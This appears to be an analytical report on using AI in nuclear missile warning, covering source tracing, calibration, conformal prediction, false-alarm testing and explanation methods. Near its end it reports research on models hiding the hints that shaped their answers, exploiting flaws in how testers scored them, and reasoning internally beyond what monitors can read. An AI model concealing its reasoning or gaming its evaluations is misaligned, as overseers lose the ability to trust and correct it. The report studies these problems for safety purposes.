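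Suppose an officer starts with a 1% chance that the warheads have moved, and each independent item of evidence is five times as likely if they have. Four such items would multiply the odds by 625 and raise the chance to about 86%. If the old image has no value as evidence and the other three items count as one, the odds rise only fivefold and the chance is about 5%. The unused image would lower that chance further.

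The screen includes item 5 because a list of a draft's sources can't show what the draft left out. The analyst's note about Minab was an example of such missing evidence. To find it, software has to search for unused reports about the same place, including reports in other systems. There may be many, since Maven takes in more than 160 intelligence feeds, according to an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*.

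The chain is often less clear than in the example. An allied service may refuse to say where it got a report. In that case, the screen should show the origin as unknown, and the officer should not count the report as independent.

News coverage of the Chinese ship shows the same pattern in practice. By 21 September at least six other outlets had described the incident, all relying on CNN's article and its four anonymous sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but in CNN's article the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered the problem. A program that counted articles would find seven confirmations, and it might treat the Jerusalem Post's mistake as a detail from a new source.

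### How often a model's citations support its claims

Many chatbots now attach citations that look like a record of their sources, but researchers have found that the cited source often does not support the claim. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and compared each statement with the sources cited for it. Even when OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

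In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists at 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer models may cite more accurately. The studies also used public web pages on medicine and news. An intelligence file has more fragments, code names and contradictions, and its authors may be trying to deceive the reader. No public study seems to have measured citation accuracy on such material, so an officer can't assume that either figure applies.

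Checking a few citations at random is only a partial remedy. If 30% of citations fail to support their claims, an officer who opens three has about a 66% chance of finding a bad one. If 5% fail, the chance is only about 14%, and a single bad citation could be the one that matters. An officer does better to open the source for the claim on which the conclusion depends. In the ship case, that claim was the identification of the cargo, and the question was whether any original document mentioned nuclear components.

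### Why checking has to come first

A complete and accurate record of sources can still be too long to check during an alarm. Suppose an assessment makes 20 claims and cites five one-page reports for each. At two minutes a page, reading all 100 reports would take more than three hours, far longer than a ballistic missile's flight. A longer record also makes a single outdated image harder to find among hundreds of sound entries.

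Staff can do most of this work when the assessment arrives. An analyst who did not write it can pick out the two or three claims that would most change what a commander already believes, open the original reports for each, and trace those reports to their origins. The analyst can also set an expiry date for each claim. A judgment about whether a missile brigade is on alert might last a day, while one about what a building is for might last several months. When the date passes, the screen would mark the claim as unverified until someone checks it again.

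During an alarm, the officer then has much less to read. For each main claim, the screen needs to show who checked it and when, whether any contrary report has come in since, how many separate origins the claim has, and whether it has expired.

During an alarm, a model could produce a fluent summary of an adversary's intentions within seconds, and nobody would have time to trace its sources. The summary may still point an officer to a report worth opening, but until someone has opened that report, it is a poor reason to raise the prior probability of an attack.

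### When the source is secret

Secrecy can prevent even these checks. Intelligence agencies restrict who may know an informant's identity or how a message was intercepted, because an adversary who learned these details could arrest the informant or change its codes. A missile-warning officer may have clearance to read an assessment but not the reports behind it. Chatbots add to the difficulty by mixing public and secret material in one answer, as the one in the ship case reportedly did. A model limited to what the officer can read will miss important evidence, but one that can read everything may give the officer conclusions that the officer cannot check.

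American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example of the harm this can do. An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the Germans would not let American officers question him. A commission that President George W. Bush appointed to study the failure reported in 2005 that the American assessment of the laboratories had relied almost entirely on this one man. Analysts had counted a few other sources as support, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator, and his report stayed in use.

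An agency can reveal some of what an officer needs without identifying the source. It can give the date of the evidence, the general type of source and whether the source had direct access to what it described. It can also assign each hidden source a code, so that an officer who sees "source 7" behind three reports knows that they all rely on the same source. If the same code appeared in every document, a spy who stole several could work out who source 7 was. Using new codes for each assessment would reduce that risk and still let officers spot circular reporting within an assessment.

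To check the content, the officer has to depend on someone cleared to read the original report. That person can read it in advance and confirm that it supports the claim. But some of the officer's questions may come up only during the alarm, such as whether the informant saw the warheads or heard about them from somebody else. An on-call reviewer could answer that in a sentence without naming anyone. If the officer can't reach anyone with access in time, they should tell the commander that the claim is unchecked and give the estimate with and without it.

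## Whether a model can state its uncertainty reliably

An officer who has examined the evidence behind an output still needs to know how likely the output is to be wrong. The Pentagon's planned program for linking satellite, radar and intelligence data must supply confidence scores. A 97% score for "missile" is useful only if, in conditions like those of the alarm, about 97% of the tracks given that score are missiles.

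### Noisy data and unfamiliar data

Suppose a satellite records a dim spot through thin cloud. The few pixels may fit a burning rocket and a patch of sunlight equally well, and no amount of training would help a model tell them apart. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Now suppose the image is sharp but shows a new missile whose motor burns unlike any in the training data. The pixels may contain plenty of information that the model has not learned to use. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's training, and more training examples would reduce it.

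If the image is noisy, the officer should seek more evidence, such as the next image or a radar reading. If the object is unfamiliar, the officer should also distrust the score, because the model learned its scoring from other objects. A single percentage does not show which problem is present. Most classifiers divide 100% among the labels they were trained on, so a new object can get 99% for whichever label fits best, even if it fits poorly.

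*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes inputs that look different from the training data from inputs that contain less information about the answer. The two problems can occur together. Heavy cloud over a launch site, for example, could make an image look unlike the training data and also hide part of the site.

### What calibration measures

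Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To measure it, testers group past outputs by stated probability and count how many in each group were right. This example uses invented figures for 1,000 tracks.

| Stated chance of a missile | Tracks | Real missiles | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 0 points |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |
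| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, which averages the gaps weighted by the number of tracks in each group, is 5 points. This is much smaller than the largest gap, which is in the group an officer would take most seriously. One in five of the tracks scored at 95% was not a missile, although the score implied only one in 20.

A model can be calibrated and still be useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) points out that a model that gave the overall average for every input would pass a test of calibration. A warning program that reported a one-in-a-million chance of attack for every event might be very well calibrated but would never warn anyone.

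Calibration also depends on the mix of events. Suppose developers test a model on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, and 95% of the tracks given a score of 95% are missiles. At the Space Force's ratio of about 1,200 false events to each real one, only about 1.6% of tracks with that score would be missiles. An officer therefore needs to know which mix the developers used before treating the score as a probability.

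### Recalibration

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct an overconfident model. A neural network computes a raw score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "missile" scores 4 points higher than "sunlight" and there are no other labels, softmax gives "missile" a probability of 98%. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the difference shrinks to 2 points and the probability drops to 88%.

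Developers choose the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit labeled examples kept out of training. A few hundred examples can be enough. During an alarm, dividing each label's score by this temperature takes no noticeable time and never changes which label scores highest.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident and that temperature scaling, a correction made after training, reduced the problem well on data like the training data. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues tested many methods on data that differed from the training data. According to the short history in *Explicit Abstention Knobs*, they found that corrections made after training were inadequate, while ensembles of several models stayed calibrated.

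Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, remains a problem for temperature scaling. Lehmann and colleagues tested how well 16 pretrained image networks sorted four sets of satellite and aerial photographs by type of land or scene. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The networks' accuracy fell from about 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, but their confidence fell much less.

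For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error rose from about 3 points on clear images to 40 at the middle level of cloud. The error stayed at 40 after temperature scaling, which the researchers had fitted on clear images because developers would not normally have bad-weather images in advance. Good calibration on clear images also did not predict which networks would be well calibrated under cloud.

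When the researchers discarded the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy improved on clear images but not on severely corrupted ones, because the networks were confident in their wrong answers too. A person who reviewed only low-confidence tracks would miss these errors.

The corruption was simulated and the networks were sorting photographs of land, so the figures do not apply to infrared missile warning. The result is still relevant because warning satellites in low orbit also face constantly changing backgrounds and heavy clutter. Some newer methods do better. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method that, in tests on two standard sets of small images, had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of corruption.

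### Ensembles of models

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) used an ensemble, which is a group of models trained for the same task. Its five models were copies of one network, each trained from a different random starting point. The average of their probabilities was the prediction, and the spread among them served as a measure of uncertainty due to gaps in what the models had learned.

The spread of several models' estimates gives information that their average leaves out. If five models each give a track about a 67% chance of being a missile, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If they give 99%, 20%, 85%, 40% and 91%, the average is also 67%, but the training data evidently did not determine how to classify such a track.

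An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing to train and run as a single model. The models can run in parallel, so the ensemble need not delay an alarm if enough processors are available. Running them in parallel is easier on the ground than on a satellite, where power and processing are limited.

The evidence is less settled on how much ensembles help under distribution shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Ensembling was among the most effective methods, especially when the researchers recalibrated each model before averaging. Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembling helped only partly under moderate cloud and worsened calibration for one network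 under the heaviest cloud. Their five models shared the same pretrained network and differed only in the final layer, which probably limited how much their predictions could differ. Five missile-warning models trained on one archive would have a similar weakness, because all five could misjudge a type of missile missing from that archive.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration on data unlike the training data often made it worse on ordinary data. Designers of a warning system would have reason to accept that tradeoff, because an attack is likely to look unusual. But crews would then see less accurate confidence scores on routine launches, the only launches they can learn from.

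### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also check whether a new input resembles the training data, without relying on the model's confidence. One common method works as follows:

1. Developers run the training examples through the network and record its internal activity for each one as a list of numbers.
2. For each label, they calculate the average list and how much the examples usually vary around it.
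3. For a new track, the software measures the distance from the closest average, in units of that usual variation (the Mahalanobis distance).
4. It flags the track if the distance is greater than for, say, 99% of familiar examples.

The network has already computed the activity, so the check adds little time. A variant searches the archive for the most similar examples, and this search takes longer as the archive grows.

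The 99% setting would also flag about 1% of familiar inputs. With more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, crews would see at least 65 needless flags, or about two a day. That seems manageable, though a stricter setting would produce more of them.

A flag that the data are unfamiliar shows the officer that the model's percentage has little basis. It is not evidence for or against a missile, since a new weapon and a rare reflection of sunlight would both be unfamiliar.

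The detector can also fail if the network barely reacts to a change in the image, because there is then little to detect. Lehmann and colleagues compared networks' internal activity on clean and degraded images, using a similarity scale where 1 means no change. Similarity was about 0.82 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, which changed less, and 0.61 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers still consider internal activity a more promising signal than confidence, but they leave open whether it can produce better probabilities.

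### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single percentage with a list of possible labels and a guarantee of how often the list will include the right one. Vovk and colleagues introduced the framework in 2005. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) sets out the usual version:

1. Developers set aside n labeled examples that the model has not trained on.
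2. They give each example a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate they will accept.
4. For a new track, the software lists every label whose misfit score is no higher than that threshold.

With 999 examples and an accepted error rate of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.93, the software lists every label with a probability of at least 7%. For a track scored at 60% missile, 35% sunlight and 5% debris, it would list "missile or sunlight." Developers sort the scores in advance, so during an alarm the software only has to compare each label's probability with the 7% cutoff.

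The guarantee is:

P(true label in set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, which produces longer lists. But it requires that the calibration examples and the future case be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An adversary planning a surprise attack would try to break this condition, and a change of season or a new sensor could also break it.

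The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it depends mostly on the frequent ones. In the earlier worked example, 1 event in a million was an attack in calm times. Lists that never included "real attack" would be wrong about once in a million events, and could easily meet a 99% guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a milder form of this problem in tests on images of skin lesions. The lists met the overall guarantee but left out melanoma, a dangerous cancer, more often than promised, and included harmless moles more often than necessary.

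The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each label, which gives a guarantee for each kind of event:

P(true label in set | true label is c) ≥ 1 − α

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports that this method restored the target coverage for the rarer class in a search for drug candidates. The method works only if developers have enough examples of that class.

### No real attacks to calibrate on

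To set a threshold for "real attack," developers need labeled examples of real attacks. The position k cannot be larger than the number of examples, so that number must be at least (1/α) − 1. A 99% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 examples, because with 98, k would be 99 and there would be no 99th score. Even with 99, the threshold would be the worst score, so the lists could be very long.

There have been no real attacks of this kind. A weaker guarantee does not help, since a 90% guarantee needs nine examples and even a 50% guarantee needs one. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that the standard procedure is to set an infinite threshold when a class has too few examples. The software would then list "real attack" as a possibility for every cloud, satellite and test launch, so the guarantee would technically hold but an officer would learn nothing from it.

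Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) offer a partial solution in *Predicted Class Correction*. When a class has no calibration examples, they estimate its threshold from how the trained network separates it from similar classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this raised coverage of the worst-covered class by about 6 percentage points. But the network had already trained on photographs of those classes, and the method guarantees coverage only on average. The researchers also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, tests could not show an improvement even for a method given the right answers. Developers with no attacks to test on could not find out whether an estimated threshold worked.

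### Test launches and simulations as substitutes

Test launches are good examples of missiles because they have real motors and are observed by real sensors through real weather. At the rate American crews detect launches, developers should be able to collect 99 examples fairly quickly and calibrate the claim "this is a missile," at least for common types.

Test launches are poor examples of attacks. Countries usually test one or a few missiles at a time, from known sites and often after giving notice. An attacker might fire hundreds at once, choose unusual trajectories, jam sensors or use weapons held back from testing. A threshold based on test launches would reflect how missiles look when nobody is trying to hide them.

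Simulations can include all of these tactics, and developers can generate thousands of cases. However, 99 simulated attacks give a 99% guarantee only for attacks drawn from the same simulator, which reflects its designers' assumptions about the enemy. Nobody knows what share of real attacks would be unlike anything the simulator produces. If it were as high as 20%, the model might miss all of those attacks, and the guarantee would fall to about 79%.

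Developers can at least test parts of a simulation against real data. They could simulate launches that satellites have recorded and train a second model to tell the simulated recordings from the real ones. If it succeeds, the two sets are not exchangeable. Failure would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of launch tested. Developers could also insert simulated missiles into real infrared backgrounds, so that at least the clouds and glare are real.

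No public study seems to have measured how well either substitute would work for nuclear warning. Their most defensible use is to calibrate claims about physical events, such as whether a rocket motor is burning or where a missile is heading. Whether a launch is an attack also depends on the intentions of whoever ordered it, so a probability of attack is partly someone's opinion, even when software calculates it.

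### Testing for rare false alarms

False alarms are easier to study than attacks because harmless events happen every day, but showing that false alarms are very rare takes many events. If a system gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 harmless events, its chance of getting through n independent events without one is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 30,000 events. Testers therefore need that many independent harmless events without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. One false alarm during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 events.

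At 6,500 potential events a month, testers could collect 30,000 in about five months. But the events must be independent, and many are not. Sunlight on one bank of clouds might produce 50 tracks in an afternoon, and testers would learn little more from all 50 than from one. If testers counted only events serious enough for a routine NORAD conference, the test would take about nine years at the 1983 rate of 3,294 a year.

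A new software version also restarts the count unless testers can show that the change doesn't affect false alarms. SciTec describes continuous updates to the Space Force's infrared software, so crews might never use one version long enough to complete the test. Replaying archived data through each version is much faster, but testers would have to withhold part of the archive from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to those events. Replays also can't show how a version will handle a sensor that didn't exist when the data were collected.

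A system that passes a peacetime test could still have a higher false-alarm rate in a crisis. By the same arithmetic, showing that the system misses fewer than 1% of attacks would require it to detect about 300 real attacks without a miss.

### Stated confidence in language models

Language models can give a percentage for any judgment, even one for which nobody has counted past outcomes. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how sure they were of their answers. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

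The models tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and their stated confidence was checked against official life tables. When the guess had to be within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. Models built to reason before answering did much better on this task, with an average calibration error of about 4 points, compared with 15 for the others. Assessing an adversary's intentions is closer to the hard questions, so high stated confidence deserves the most suspicion there.

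*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with mixed results. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and stated 25% confidence each time would average 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser would. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person's score is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

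The most accurate model in that test was not the best calibrated, and one of Google's newest models was by far the worst calibrated. An agency therefore can't assume that a more capable or newer model gives more reliable percentages, and should test each model on the kind of question the agency needs answered.

Some research suggests that a model's stated confidence is partly separate from the computation that produces its answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found small groups of components in two models that raised stated confidence on wrong answers, and adjusting these components improved calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked to state their confidence as a percentage gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The probabilities the models assigned to words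 as they wrote were considerably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An officer who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" may get a fluent reply that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give wrong answers to factual questions instead. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only one model answered more questions correctly. In late October the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at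 high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so they are not the chance that a given answer is wrong. If a model answered 75% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest, about one in six of its answers would be wrong. If it guessed wrongly on only 4% of the rest, about one in 76 would be.

A low rate can also come from refusing most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, but that does not make it a good source of facts. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. An agency that changes this setting to get faster answers in a crisis may change how often the model guesses.

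Developers can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with slightly better accuracy. The later figure of 59% may reflect the firm's removal of some easy questions in October rather than a step back. None of these tests used intelligence reports, where evidence is often deliberately false and the correct answer may stay unknown for years.

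### Separating likelihood from confidence

American intelligence analysts have a standard way of expressing uncertainty, and software could follow it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) Analysts must express likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

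| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence depends on factors such as the quality and quantity of the sources. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts must also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, name the signs that would raise or lower it.

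The distinction between likelihood and confidence fits the two kinds of uncertainty in a model fairly well. A model might give a score of 60% to both a dim spot of a familiar kind and an object unlike anything in its training data. Both scores mean "likely", but only the first warrants high confidence.

In practice, analysts have struggled with the distinction. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, found that the directive had never defined confidence levels and that agencies used different criteria for them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The researchers also noted that it makes no sense to judge with "low confidence" that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. If the basis is that weak, the likelihood should not be so close to 100%. Likewise, a model should not report 99% for an object its own detector has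 flagged as unfamiliar.

The scale is also too coarse for nuclear warning, so an officer needs the number as well as the word. Its lowest term starts at 1%, so it has no term for the 0.05% chance of attack in the earlier example, in which a satellite alarm sounded in calm times and a working radar then detected nothing. "Very likely" covers 80% to 95%, so the chance of being wrong can be anywhere from one in five to one in 20.

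Experiments support giving both the word and its numerical range. Intelligence analysts have long interpreted the same words differently. In 1951 an American estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who oversaw it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people online. When readers saw only the words, an average of 32% of their interpretations matched the official ranges. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word. Offering the ranges in a separate window or a pop-up did not help much, probably because readers had to take an extra step.

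Budescu and colleagues found in 2014 that people in 24 countries read the likelihood terms in climate reports as closer to 50% than intended. Adding numerical ranges to the text reduced the error. If a warning used such terms, officers could similarly underestimate a 97% chance and overestimate a 2% chance. Most participants were members of the public with no deadline, so officers might do better because of their training or worse because of time pressure.

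An officer could do little with "Missile attack: 97%," because it does not separate the missile from the attack or show where the number came from. The following invented statement would be more useful:

> The satellite track resembles a burning rocket and is almost certainly a missile (97%). Of 400 past operational tracks with this score, 388 were missiles. Confidence in this figure is high because the track resembles those 400. A working radar should detect a real missile by 14:09. There is no tested estimate of whether this is an attack.

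The officer can ask for the 400 tracks to be ready before any alarm, call the radar site now, and know at 14:09 whether the evidence has strengthened or weakened. The statement justifies those steps and perhaps some reversible precautions, but it does not support a launch.

If the track were unfamiliar, the software should withhold its 97% score and report that the score has not been tested on such objects. The officer could then go straight to the infrared clip and the radar.

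## Whether explanation methods can show why a model raised an alarm

An officer who sees the label "missile" may want to know why the software applied it. An explanation method produces a human-readable account of why a model gave an output. The account is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the output. An unfaithful account could lead an officer to dismiss a justified doubt. But even a faithful account may not help the officer decide whether a missile is in the air.

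### A reflection labeled as a launch

In an invented case modeled on the 1983 alarm, an infrared satellite records a bright spot over a foreign missile field shortly after dawn. The spot drifts slowly for 20 seconds. A classifier labels it a missile launch with a score of 94%, but the source is sunlight reflecting off thin ice cloud.

*EFLNet* (2023) compares learned networks that detect small infrared targets, and most of them tended to raise false alarms over locally bright patches. The paper's own network performed better on the sample images, so suitable training helps.

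### Heat maps

A heat map colors each part of an image by its influence on the score. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate this for every pixel at once by running the network forward and then backward. Another method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time, reruns the network and records how far the score falls.

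In the invented case, both maps would highlight the bright spot. They would also highlight it if the spot were a rocket, so the officer learns only that the classifier responded to something already visible on the screen. A heat map is more useful when it highlights something irrelevant, such as a faulty pixel at the edge of the frame, because that gives the officer a specific reason to distrust the label.

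### Dividing the score among features

Some classifiers, such as Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks, work from measurements of a track instead of an image. For these models, software can divide the score among the features using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its players. The contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

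Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S keep their actual values and the software fills in the others from past tracks. Suppose the classifier uses three features: the spot's brightness, its drift and the site below it.

| Features supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
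| Brightness | 40% |
| Drift | 16% |
| Site | 22% |
| Brightness and drift | 58% |
| Brightness and site | 64% |
| Drift and site | 28% |
| All three | 94% |

The formula gives the same result as adding the features in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution. Brightness adds 30 points when it comes first, 42 when it comes second and 66 when it comes last. Each position occurs in two of the six orders, so the average is 46 points. The same calculation gives 22 points for the site and 16 for the drift. These three contributions and the starting 10% add up to the 94%.

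The officer learns from this that brightness matters most, and can ask what else could be that bright. The 22 points for the site partly reflect where launches usually happen, so an officer who raises the estimate again because there is a missile field below counts the location twice.

However, a real missile with the same brightness, drift and site would get the same score and the same three contributions. If software computes an explanation only from the model and its input, two events with identical inputs will get identical explanations. To tell them apart, the officer needs data the model did not have. If the input contained a clue that the model did not use, an explanation might reveal the omission, but only to someone who already knew what to look for.

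The result also depends on which past tracks engineers use to fill in the missing features. If they used only tracks over missile fields, the site's calculated contribution would be zero, even though the classifier would be unchanged.

### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the label. If f is the model's score and d measures the difference between two tracks, the software looks for an altered version x′ of the original track x that minimizes d(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) below 50%. For the reflection, it might report that a spot 35% dimmer would not have counted as a launch. This shows how close the track was to the 50% threshold, but not whether a rocket or a cloud made it bright. Without limits on the search, the altered track may also be physically impossible.

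Software can also retrieve the past tracks that most resemble the new one, with a record of what each turned out to be. It usually measures resemblance by comparing the network's internal activity, so the examples it picks can repeat the classifier's mistake. If the classifier mistakes reflected sunlight for a rocket because both produce similar activity in the network, the five closest matches might all be launches. A better display would show the closest launches beside the closest reflections. The software could also search for tracks recorded with the sun in a similar position, which doesn't depend on the network.

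The table estimates how long each method would take if one run of the classifier took a millisecond.

| Method | What it displays | Computing time | What the officer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat map | A glow over the spot | A few milliseconds | Whether the spot is a rocket |
| Occlusion, 64 patches in each of 30 frames | A blockier glow | 2 seconds | The same |
| Shapley values, 3 features | +46, +22 and +16 points | 8 milliseconds | What else could be that bright |
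| Exact Shapley values, 30 features | 30 contributions | 12 days | Which of the 30 matter |
| Sampled Shapley values, 2,000 runs | 30 approximate contributions | 2 seconds | The same, and how rough they are |
| Counterfactual, 500 runs | "35% dimmer" | Half a second | Whether that margin is large |
| Similar cases from 100,000 tracks | Labeled clips | Under a second | Whether the clips really look alike |

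Exact Shapley values take so long to compute because each added feature doubles the number of groups to test. There is a shortcut for models built from decision trees. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2022) reported exact values for 1.2 million rows of data a second on eight graphics processors. Computing time is therefore rarely the obstacle in an alarm, and most of the delay comes from what is listed in the last column.

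*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) proposes that an explanation is intelligible if the person who receives it can refute it. By this standard, a claim about the missile is more useful to an officer than a claim about the model. A radar crew can contradict "A rocket is climbing through 50 kilometers", but an officer can find little to refute in "Brightness added 46 points", because it correctly describes the software.

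### Testing whether explanations are faithful

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's internal settings with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but some popular methods kept producing nearly the same picture, which mostly traced edges in the image.

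This failure would be especially hard to notice in infrared warning. A method that only traced contrast would highlight a bright spot on a dark background whatever the classifier was doing, and its map would look convincing. Engineers can run the randomization test before any alarm occurs and discard methods that fail. But passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the model, not that they identify the right causes.

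Different methods also produce conflicting explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that common methods often ranked the features behind the same prediction differently, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose among them. In the reflection case, the spot might be so bright that making it slightly brighter would barely change the score. A gradient method would then rate brightness as unimportant, while the Shapley method gives it 46 points. Both results could be correct, because the gradient method measures the effect of a small change and the Shapley method measures the effect of removing the feature altogether. An officer with two minutes shouldn't have to work that out, so a warning center would need to choose one method in advance and train crews on it.

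A simple check is to remove the feature that supposedly mattered most and rerun the classifier. Without brightness, the score falls from 94% to 28%, which supports the Shapley result.

### What language models write about their reasons

A language model that summarizes an alarm can also explain its reasoning in sentences, which are much easier to read than a list of contributions. But the sentences may leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and they justified wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

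Models built to reason before answering can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Suppose a language model reads the satellite report along with a note that a senior commander expects an attack. It concludes that the launch is real and cites only the spot's brightness. If a model mentions such a note only a quarter of the time when the note influenced it, its explanation omits the note 75% of the time in those cases, and almost always when the note had no influence. The omission therefore lowers the odds that the note mattered by only about a quarter. A better test is to delete the note and run the model again,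 which takes seconds and doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of recent papers, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning remained effective on tasks that needed several steps. It also describes training models to admit when they were exploiting a flaw in how testers scored them, which cut undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%.

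Newer models may need to write out fewer reasoning steps. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that upgrades its model could get better answers but a less complete record of how the model reached them.

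### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly. Earlier tools for this produced diagrams and long lists of components, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says these tools "don't speak for themselves." The company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words, by which time a missile would have landed. The diagrams, called attribution graphs, also explained only a minority of prompts, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

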